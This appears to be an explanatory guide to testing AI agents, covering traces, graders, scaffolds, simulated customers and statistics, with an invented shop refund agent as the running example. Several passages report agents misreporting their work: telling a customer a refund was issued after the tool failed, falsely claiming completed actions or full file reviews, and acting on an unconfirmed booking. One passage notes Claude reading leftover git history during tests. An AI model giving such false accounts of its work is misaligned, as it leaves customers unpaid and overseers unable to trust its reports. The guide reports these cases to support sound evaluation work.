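# Evaluating and debugging multi-step AI agents

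## What is being tested when an agent is tested

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task over many steps. The model calls tools, such as a search function, a code interpreter or a company's order database, and the results shape what it does next. Companies use agents to repair software, book travel and answer customer requests. Agent evaluation measures how well these systems do their work. The evaluator prepares tasks, lets the agent attempt each one, usually several times, and checks the results against stated criteria. Debugging means looking for the point where a failed attempt went wrong.

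Evaluating and debugging are both harder with an agent than with a chatbot that answers one question. An agent changes things such as files, bookings and account balances, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The same request can also succeed one day and fail the next, even if nobody has changed the system.

### The agent loop

The word "agent" has had many meanings, but engineers have largely settled on one. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) describes an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where having a goal implies that the loop stops at some point.

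*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software runs the requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

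The model works from its context, which is everything the software has given it so far and which grows with every pass. A single request to Codex can involve hundreds of tool calls, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has to shorten or summarise the history in long tasks.

In Bolin's account, the agent's closing message signals that the loop has ended. The basic loop does not check whether that message matches the state of the world.

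### A refund agent

Take an invented online shop whose support agent handles refunds. A customer has sent back a lamp, gives the order number, 4471, and the postcode on the order, and asks for the money. The lamp's list price was $80. With a discount code the customer paid $72, plus $6 for shipping. The shop's policy is to refund the price paid, without shipping, up to 30 days after delivery, so the right amount is $72. A good attempt could go like this:

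| Step | The model's response | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_up_order(4471)` | One lamp: list price $80, paid $72, shipping $6; delivery 12 days ago; return received |
| 2 | `verify_identity(4471, postcode)` | Match |
| 3 | `read_policy("refunds")` | Price paid, without shipping, up to 30 days after delivery |
| 4 | `calculate(78 - 6)` | 72 |
| 5 | `issue_refund(4471, 72.00)` | Refund R-903 created |
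| 6 | Message to the customer: $72 is on its way to your card | Conversation ends |

This is a condensed *trace*. A full trace contains all the messages, tool calls and tool results from an attempt, plus any reasoning that the system records. Each row is a *step*, meaning one model response and the tool result or message that follows it. The whole attempt is a *run*.

The run is an attempt at a *task*, a test case with a fixed starting state and stated success criteria. Here the starting state includes order 4471, a delivery 12 days ago, a lamp back in the warehouse and no earlier refund. The criteria might be that the database ends up with exactly one refund of $72 on that order and no unrelated changes, and that the agent verified the customer's identity before issuing it. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends, here the contents of the shop's database. A *grader*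 (code, a model or a person) decides whether the run, or some part of it, succeeded.

Testing an agent involves two pieces of software that are easy to confuse. The *scaffold* is the part of the agent that lets a bare model issue refunds. It consists of prompts, tools and control code, and it goes live with the product. The tester uses a separate *test harness* to load order 4471 into a fresh copy of the database, start the run, connect a stand-in for the customer, save the trace and collect the grades.

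These terms vary between writers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", a trace a "transcript" and the test harness an "evaluation harness". Many papers call the scaffold "the harness", so readers have to work out whether "harness" means the scaffold or the test harness.

### When the message and the database disagree

Suppose the payment service goes down briefly during a second run. Steps 1 to 4 go as before. At step 5 the refund tool returns a timeout error, but at step 6 the model produces the same message as in the first run, saying that $72 is on its way to the customer's card. The refunds table has no row for order 4471. Anyone who read only the conversation would count this run as a success, and the customer wouldn't notice the missing refund for about a week.

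Here the trace shows the failure because the error appears in step 5, which is partly luck. If the tool had returned "request accepted" and the payment service had then dropped the request, the trace would look correct, and only a database query would reveal the missing refund.

An agent can also reach the right outcome by the wrong steps. If it skips step 2 and pays $72 to whoever asked, the refunds table ends up exactly as it should, and only the trace shows that the agent never verified the customer's identity. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this gap in *τ-bench*, their benchmark, which tests retail and airline support agents by comparing the final database with a goal state. An agent can break the shop's policy by registering a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. Anthropic sketches a refund test that checks the environment for a processed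 refund and the tool calls for the identity check.

Agents sometimes report work that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by models from the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Most runs succeeded. Among the failures, the agent's last message claimed a completed action in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, though a single domain cannot establish that the checking was the cause. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases such as "has been processed", a crude method that nevertheless agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200. These false reports occurred in about 6% of all runs, which would still leave many customers waiting for money at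 a shop with thousands of refund requests a day.

Newer models have the same problem in a different setting. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, and then compared each final report with the trace. In 67.9% of runs, at least one file never reached the model's context. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report. The agents had explicit instructions to describe how they scoped the review, and the files were small enough to fit in each model's context.

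An agent's false belief about the state of the world can also do damage before the run ends. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that treated a travel booking as confirmed without ever capturing the confirmation page, then created two real calendar events from the reservation details.

### The model and the scaffold together

A test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold working together. In the second refund run, the model wrote the false message, but a different scaffold could have prevented the failure with the same model, either by retrying after a timeout or by checking for the refund record before sending the closing message. The database, the payment service and the success criteria are outside the agent.

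The scaffold can have a large effect on an agent's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scaffold builds the context, passes on tool calls, handles errors, compresses the history and ends the run. It also collects published results in which only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models in a single scaffold were only 4.9 points apart.

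Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing, can depend heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after two changes. The official scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found the same kind of gap with another model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in one that preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories, both at the maximum reasoning setting. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.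 The standard scaffold compares models on equal terms, and the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. If its scaffold drops the oldest messages in a long conversation, the policy text may be gone by the time the model works out the amount. The resulting $80 refund would make it look as if the model cannot follow a policy.

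Other comparisons find much smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in three scaffold settings on long AI research tasks. Each model's best score out of three runs differed by at most 0.035 between settings, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. The average over three runs varied more, rising by 0.055 for Kimi K2.7-Code when it moved to its own developer's scaffold. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds with two models over 300 runs. Pass rates were within 8 points of each other, and most of the differences could not be distinguished from chance, but the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per solved task differed 40-fold.

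Established coding scaffolds may all supply what the model needs, while the original ARC-AGI-3 scaffold may have left out something essential. Even so, adjusting scores by a fixed amount cannot correct for the scaffold. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four scaffolds with four models in a study of 52,168 runs, and the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and with the benchmark. A score therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and scaffold, and a team that swaps the model or rewrites the scaffold has a new agent to test.

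### How this differs from testing an answer or a program

Testing a single answer requires a prompt, a response and a way to check the response. An ordinary deterministic program is also fairly easy to test, since the same input from the same starting state should give the same output every time. The refund agent is harder to test because it does more than give a single answer, and its output can vary even when the input and starting state are the same.

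An agent can reach the right result by several routes. It might read the policy before it looks up the order, or do the subtraction without a calculator. A test that required the table's five tool calls in order would reject good runs. The usual remedy is to check the final state instead. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that this method accepts any path that reaches the target state, but ignores how efficient or pleasant the interaction was. Even a target state can be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, although the solution was better for the customer than the one the test's designers intended.

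The agent also changes the environment it is tested in. After the first run, order 4471 has a refund, so a second run on the same database is a different task, and a correct agent should decline to issue another refund. Within a run, each result affects the next decision. If step 1 returns the wrong order, the agent may carry out the remaining five steps correctly and still refund the wrong purchase.

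Results also vary between runs. Models sample their output partly at random, so two runs from an identical starting state can diverge at the first word. A simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, adds more variation. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but the probability that all eight runs of a task succeeded was only about 25%. The second figure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, with k = 8; pass@k is the probability that at least one does.

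### From answer keys to databases

Early benchmarks for language models mostly had an answer key. RACE, for example, used reading questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. When models began to use tools, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and similar tests checked whether a model chose the right function and arguments, and many tests of web agents compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks whose graders inspect answers, pages and the sites' databases, so that any valid route can pass. Their best agent scored 14.41%, compared with 78.24% for people. SWE-bench applied the same idea to software, using real bug reports and grading fixes by running the project's tests. On its Verified version,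 according to Anthropic, models went from 40% to over 80% within a year. In 2024 τ-bench added a simulated customer and a written policy to the database check, and τ²-bench later let the customer act on the environment too. More recent benchmarks check both the trace and the outcome. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-records software, a run passes only if the actions, their arguments and order, the reply and the final records are all correct, and the agent has not changed any records it shouldn't have.

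## Why a few informal checks are not enough

### The usual practice

The developer of the refund agent will probably begin by talking to it. They ask for a refund on the lamp, try a late return and an order number that doesn't exist, and release the agent if the answers look right. Practitioners call this a "vibe check". Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly chatbots, search tools and summarisers. Twelve of them start this way, and only three could explain with any clarity what they do. Users also test models this way. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all technical, and 82% had judged a model by trying their own prompts on it.

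Companies that sell AI products are often not much more systematic. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 of them and found that 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task and 25.9% had no explicit criteria for a good result. About 63% had little confidence that a model update had improved their product.

A team without a benchmark may still do more than spot checks. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in real use, and 15 of the teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 respondents to a question about evaluation had people check the agent's output. An employee who approves every refund can stop a wrong payment before it goes out, unlike a developer who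 only tries five refunds.

Conventional software tests are not enough either. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. About 87% had conventional tests, but only half had evaluations, benchmarks or tests with hostile inputs, and tests of tool use over several steps were rare. A conventional test can confirm that `issue_refund` writes the correct row when it receives $72, but not that the model will send it $72.

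### What five clean runs establish

Small errors at each step of an agent's work can easily add up to a 20% failure rate on refund requests. At that rate, a developer who runs five checks has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of seeing no failures.

The calculation also works in reverse. An agent with failure rate p produces n clean runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%, so that

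p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs in a row | Chance of this if the agent fails 20% of the time | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 59 | about 2 in a million | just under 5% |

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n for larger values of n. This is known as the rule of three. A team that wants evidence of a failure rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure.

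Five clean runs are too few to rule much out. An agent with a true failure rate of 45% would still produce them one time in twenty. The bound doesn't mean that a 45% failure rate is likely, since an agent that never fails would also produce five clean runs.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the requests are representative of what customers will ask. Spot checks usually violate both assumptions. Say that one request in five concerns an order paid partly with a gift card, and that the agent gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its overall failure rate is 20%, and five requests picked at random from the shop's inbox would all pass 33% of the time. But the lamp refund would pass every time, whether the developer ran it five times or five hundred. Runs on the same afternoon may also all use a payment service that is working, so they don't test how the agent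 handles timeouts. And somebody has to check the refunds table before counting a run as a pass, since the agent's closing message can be false.

### Choosing which results count

Developers tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the prompt, and they phrase requests like someone who knows what the tools need. For example, a developer supplies the order number and postcode, while a customer may write that "the lamp thing" went back last week and ask where the money is.

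Stopping at the first success distorts the result further. An agent that fails 80% of the time still has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of succeeding at least once in five tries. A developer who tries up to five times and remembers only that the refund went through has in effect measured pass@5, but a customer who asks once has a 20% chance of success (pass@1).

The same thing happens with prompts. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of an agent's instructions, tries each on five requests, and keeps one that passes all five. If every version fails 20% of the time, the chance that at least one passes all five is about 98%. Even if every version fails half the time, the chance is 27%. The winning prompt looks better than the others only by luck, because the developer tried ten. *Prompting Considered Harmful*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, calls this "prompt-hacking" and compares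 it to p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one yields a significant result. Its examples include leaving failed prompts out of a paper and never checking whether a successful prompt still works when repeated or slightly reworded. The piece doesn't estimate how common this is, but the arithmetic applies to anyone who selects and tests prompts on the same few cases. The remedy is to test the chosen prompt on requests that weren't used to choose it.

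Informal testing also makes it easy to change the agent's instructions and the test request at the same time. If the agent refuses the lamp refund, the developer may add a line to the instructions and also include the postcode in the next request. If the refund then succeeds, either change could be the reason.

### Checks that leave no record

Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, analysed reports by 99 software engineering students whose teams had built applications around language models. The most common approach was manual exploratory testing with stated goals. The second most common was ad hoc testing, which typically left no documentation or repeatable steps. Professionals describe their work in similar terms. One professional interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues called their own evaluation "not at all scientific".

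A missing record becomes a problem when the developer needs to repeat the check. Suppose that a month later the developer adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to be stricter about late returns, and wants to know whether ordinary refunds still work. Remembering that "refunds worked" isn't enough, because repeating the old check requires the exact request, the state of the database and the correct result. Comparing the two results also requires knowing which model and prompt produced the first one.

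An agent can change even if its developer leaves it alone, because providers update their models. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break workflows built around the old model's behaviour. When a team has no repeatable tests, Anthropic says, users typically report that the agent feels worse after a change, and the team can only guess, fix the complaint and hope that nothing else broke. Anthropic adds that teams without tests need weeks to try out a new model, while teams with tests can upgrade in days. Anthropic gains from quick upgrades because it sells models, but its reasoning is sound.

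Even a written record may contain too little detail to act on, for example if it notes only that an answer was bad and the day it happened. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had collected plenty of results but still couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, document retrieval or the model. They call this the "results-actionability gap".

### How far to trust an impression

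People can misjudge a tool even after using it for many hours. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools in the first half of 2025.

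Before the work, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers reported their own times for each task, and those times showed a slowdown. Yet after about 15 tasks each, the same developers thought they had worked faster, and only the comparison between randomly assigned tasks revealed the error. The trial measured speed, so it is indirect evidence about how well developers can judge an agent's reliability, but that judgement can be wrong in the same way if nobody counts the failures.

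The slowdown itself doesn't describe today's agents. Becker and colleagues warned that it might not hold for other settings or later models. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable and the true speedup probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This is the same selection problem as in the spot check, except that here developers' choices left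 out cases in which AI did best.

Later estimates are higher but still uncertain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR doubts that the speedups are this large, and its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work. In July, Kwa (2026), writing for METR, used Anthropic's figures for merged code to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Today's users are probably right that agents make them faster, but they may still badly misjudge how much.

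### What informal checks are good for

Informal checks work best early on, when an agent still has obvious faults. Anthropic says teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition, and its own Claude Code team relied on feedback from employees and users before adding formal tests to the coding agent. Early changes also tend to have large effects. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a small prompt change might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and about 20 realistic queries were often enough to see the effect.

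A small sample is enough to detect a large effect. If 20 tasks are independent, an agent with a 30% success rate gets 12 or more right only about 0.5% of the time, and an agent with an 80% success rate gets fewer than 12 right about 1% of the time, so the test will rarely confuse the two. A later improvement from 80% to 85% would raise the expected score only from 16 to 17, and chance alone often moves the score by more than that. Anthropic accordingly recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and moving to larger or harder sets as the agent matures. Twenty saved queries are already a small test set, and the fact that a small sample can be enough is no reason to leave them unrecorded.

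People using an agent freely can also find failures that nobody thought to test for. People trying out Anthropic's research agent noticed that it kept choosing content farms, websites built to rank well in searches, over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. The automated tests had missed this. Developers can also learn from watching users that they have misjudged a result. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described sessions in which the user was delighted with something the engineers saw as a bug. A general benchmark can't easily measure how well a model suits a particular person's work, and 86% of the people in Itzhak and colleagues' survey had come across a model that felt quite different from what its scores suggested.

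Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that teams should build on them rather than eliminate them. Some of their interviewees already do. One kept a list of what they liked and disliked in the output, then turned the list into explicit criteria. Another tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses for users to rate.

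A single failure is also far more informative than a single success. If the agent refunds $80 for the lamp even once, the developer knows that it can overpay, however many later runs are correct. Informal checks are therefore good for finding failures, but poor for estimating how often they happen or whether a small change has helped. A developer who sees the $80 refund should save the order, the customer's request and the correct amount before changing the prompt, so that the next version can be tested on the same case.

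## Writing test tasks and controlling the test environment

### Choosing the first tasks

The request that produced the $80 refund can become the shop's first test task. Anthropic advises teams to start with what they already check by hand, then go through the bug tracker and support queue, beginning with the failures that matter most to users. A task taken from a support ticket tests a real request in the customer's own words. The shop should replace the customer's details with invented ones, since engineers copy test data freely.

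Tickets cover only the failures somebody noticed and reported. A customer who gets $60 instead of $72 will complain, but one who gets $80 may not. So the team also needs to write tasks from the refund policy, rule by rule. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 507 business tasks this way, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. They listed common kinds of request, wrote a template for each and filled the templates with synthetic records, without using customer logs.

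Writing tasks also brings out disagreements about the product. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in an unusual case. For example, they may disagree about whether the agent should refund the shipping if a lamp arrives broken, and someone has to decide before that task can be written.

### A refund task in full

The lamp task could look like this:

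| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Origin | A ticket about an $80 refund for a lamp that cost the customer $72 |
| Date and time in the test | 14 October 2026, 10:00 |
| Starting state | Order 4471: one lamp, list price $80, $72 paid by card, $6 shipping, delivery on 2 October, return received on 9 October, no refund. Order 4480, same customer: a second lamp for $80, delivery on 5 October, no return |
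| What the agent has | Its normal instructions and tools, and the refund policy: price paid, without shipping, to the original card, up to 30 days after delivery, once the item is back and the postcode matches |
| Customer's first message | "Hi, I sent the lamp back last week. Where's my money?" |
| Facts the customer gives only when asked | Order number 4471; the postcode on the order |
| Customer's wishes | Money back on the card, no store credit; accepts $72; leaves after a clear yes or no |
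| Required at the end | Exactly one refund on order 4471, for $72.00, to the original card |
| Required along the way | A successful identity check before the refund |
| Forbidden | Any other change to orders, refunds or customer records |
| Reference solution | Ask for the order number and postcode, look up the order, check the customer's identity, read the policy, refund $72.00, tell the customer |

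The test sets a fixed date because the right answer depends on it. If the test used the computer's real clock, order 4471 would fall outside the 30-day window after 1 November. The grader would then fail every agent that correctly refused the refund, and someone would look for the fault in the agent rather than in the test. The second lamp lets the test catch an agent that refunds the wrong order, which would be impossible with only one order in the database.

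Task instructions in τ-bench include the simulated customer's preferences so that the customer's choices don't differ between runs. Yao and colleagues found that if an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the customer could answer differently each time, so no single final database was correct. They drafted an instruction for each task, ran an agent on it, read the trace and reworded the instruction until they saw no ambiguity left. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task with a success rate at or near zero.

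### Checking that the task is fair

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. They should also be able to pass the task themselves. Two members of the shop's support team could mark the same few traces separately. Suppose that in one trace the customer posted the lamp on day 29 and it arrived on day 33. If one team member accepts the refund and the other rejects it, the fault is in the policy because it doesn't specify which date counts. The shop has to settle the rule or drop the task before it can count either answer as the agent's mistake.

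A reference solution is a worked answer that passes every grader. It proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one correct run. The developer can run the lamp solution as a script, with no model involved, and then run it again without the refund step to confirm that the graders reject the incomplete version.

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) automates this check for tasks in which a customer's phone isn't working properly. Each small problem comes with code that creates the fault, for example by switching on aeroplane mode, code that repairs it, and code that tests whether the phone works. A program combines these problems into larger tasks and confirms that the final test passes after all the repairs but not before. It built 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of problems, and the benchmark uses 114 of those tasks.

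A task can have a reference solution and still contain a hidden requirement, because the person who wrote the solution knew what the grader would check. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task involves writing a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check for it at a specific path, an agent can write a working script and fail. The lamp task would have the same flaw if its grader required a reason code that was in neither the policy nor the tool description.

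According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task itself is most often broken. Li and colleagues removed tasks with broken tools, ambiguous goals or conversations that repeatedly failed to end. But a team that deletes every task its agent fails will end up with an easy test. There is good reason to keep a task that no agent has passed yet if it has a working reference solution and two experts agree on it.

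### Cases where the agent should refuse

An agent that pays every customer the price on the order, whether or not it is owed, would pass the lamp task. Anthropic faced the same problem when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai, its chat product. A test with only questions that need a search would have favoured a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

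The easiest way to write a refusal task for the refund agent is to copy the lamp task and change one fact. The developer can move the delivery back to 2 September, add an earlier refund, give the customer the wrong postcode or leave the lamp in the post. In each case, the database should be the same at the end of the run as at the start. An agent that crashes on its first step also leaves the database unchanged, so these tasks also need to check that the agent tells the customer the answer is no, and why. Some refusals should also include an alternative. In one airline task from Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, the customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent should say no and offer to cancel and rebook.

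A test set with equal numbers of refunds and refusals won't match the shop's inbox, where most requests may be legitimate. Reporting the two success rates separately is better than averaging them. An agent that gets 98% of valid requests and 60% of invalid ones right averages 79%, and so does an agent with the two figures reversed, but the first often refunds invalid requests while the second often refuses valid ones.

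### The simulated customer

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues simulate the customer, because a fixed list of customer messages won't work when one agent may ask for the postcode first and another for the order number. The agent has the policy and can reach the database only through its tools. The simulated customer has a private instruction with an identity, a goal and some preferences, and it sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. Neither side sees the goal state.

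In one retail task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The only correct change to the database is the return of the water bottle, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

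The simulated customer opens with a request. The agent can call as many tools as it needs before it replies. The harness adds the reply to the customer's history and prompts the customer model for the next message. The exchange continues until the customer model produces a stop signal, and then the harness grades the run. The customer's wording varies from run to run, but the facts stay the same.

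In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. Barres and colleagues also gave the customer tools. In their telecom tasks, the agent can enable roaming on the customer's line, but only the customer can switch off aeroplane mode, using a simulated phone with 30 functions. Much of the difficulty comes from having to give the customer instructions they can follow. When the researchers removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools and a written summary of the problem, the success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, both models from spring 2025.

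The telecom tasks also vary the customer's personality. Agents tended to do better with an office administrator who uses a phone every day than with an anxious retired librarian who shares information only when asked. Tasks with no described personality were about as hard as the librarian's, or harder.

### How a poor simulated customer distorts the score

A simulated customer can make mistakes that cause the agent to fail. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both sides. The customer made an error in 40% of the retail conversations, and in 12% the error made the task impossible to complete. At that rate, even a perfect agent would score only about 88%. The telecom figures were lower, at 16% and 6%. The researchers attribute this to the simulated phone, whose tools and readings leave the customer model less to make up.

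The choice of customer model also affects the score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks in the τ²-bench format and tried seven models as the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each task ran only once with each customer, but a gap of 15 points over 375 tasks is too large to be due to chance.

In 24.4% of the agent's successful runs, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked, for instance by opening with a name and phone number. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, so it is hard to detect from the score. But in successful runs with such a customer, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it passed an easier test. If the customer in the lamp task starts by giving the order number and postcode, the run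 no longer tests whether the agent asks for them.

All seven customer models followed their instructions least well in telecom, the domain with the fewest customer errors in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and standards, so they don't directly contradict each other. A simulated phone gives the customer real readings to report, but it doesn't stop the customer from talking too soon. A more expensive model was not necessarily a better customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in about 78% of conversations, while Gemma 31B, an open model that cost a tenth as much, did so in about 85%. The language model that Jain and Sandhu used to judge the customers missed some faults. Of 54 telecom conversations in which the customer skipped a required action, it passed 23 on every criterion.

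Comparisons with people suggest that simulated customers are usually too easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. About 29% of the people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. People also gave fewer details at once. However, they were paid to play a role, and real customers waiting for their own money may behave differently.

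Simulated customers can bias an agent's measured success rate in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had passed them with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed five times out of five, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five. Part of the rise from 0% to 30.8% is probably a selection effect, because an agent would tend to do better on any retest of tasks picked for five straight failures. Selection is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

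The same study found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with one simulated customer would miss this gap.

Asking the model to act more like a person may not help. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend testing widely with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. The shop could ask its support staff to play the customer in 20 tasks. It should also use the same customer model whenever it compares two versions of the agent.

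### A clean start for every run

The harness has to restore the starting state before every run, so that a refund from one run doesn't carry over into the next. Leftover data can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as when Claude read the git history (the record of changes to a software project) from earlier runs in some of Anthropic's internal tests. Li and colleagues give each attempt its own session, so that no two attempts share database rows, stored tool results or side effects.

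Runs can also affect each other through the machine they share. If ten runs fail because one server ran out of memory, the failures are evidence of a single server problem, not of how well the agent performs. For the lamp task, the harness can start each run in a new container (an isolated environment for running software) with its own copy of a saved database, confirm that order 4471 has no refund before the run begins, and delete the container after grading.

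The software around the test has to stay the same too, including the service that runs the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared companies that host the same open models and found that scores differed between hosts for every model it tested. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. In one case, the setting for how much the model should reason didn't reach the host correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI also cites the model developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between two ways of connecting to its model.

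The remedy is to pin versions, which means fixing the exact version of each component and recording it with the results. For the refund agent, that covers the model and its host, the sampling settings, the scaffold, the tools, the policy text, the saved database, and the simulated customer's model and prompt. If a provider offers only a name that always points to its latest model, the team should at least record the date. The pinned versions should match those in production, because Anthropic considers it essential that the agent under test work much like the production agent.

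### Memory limits and the score

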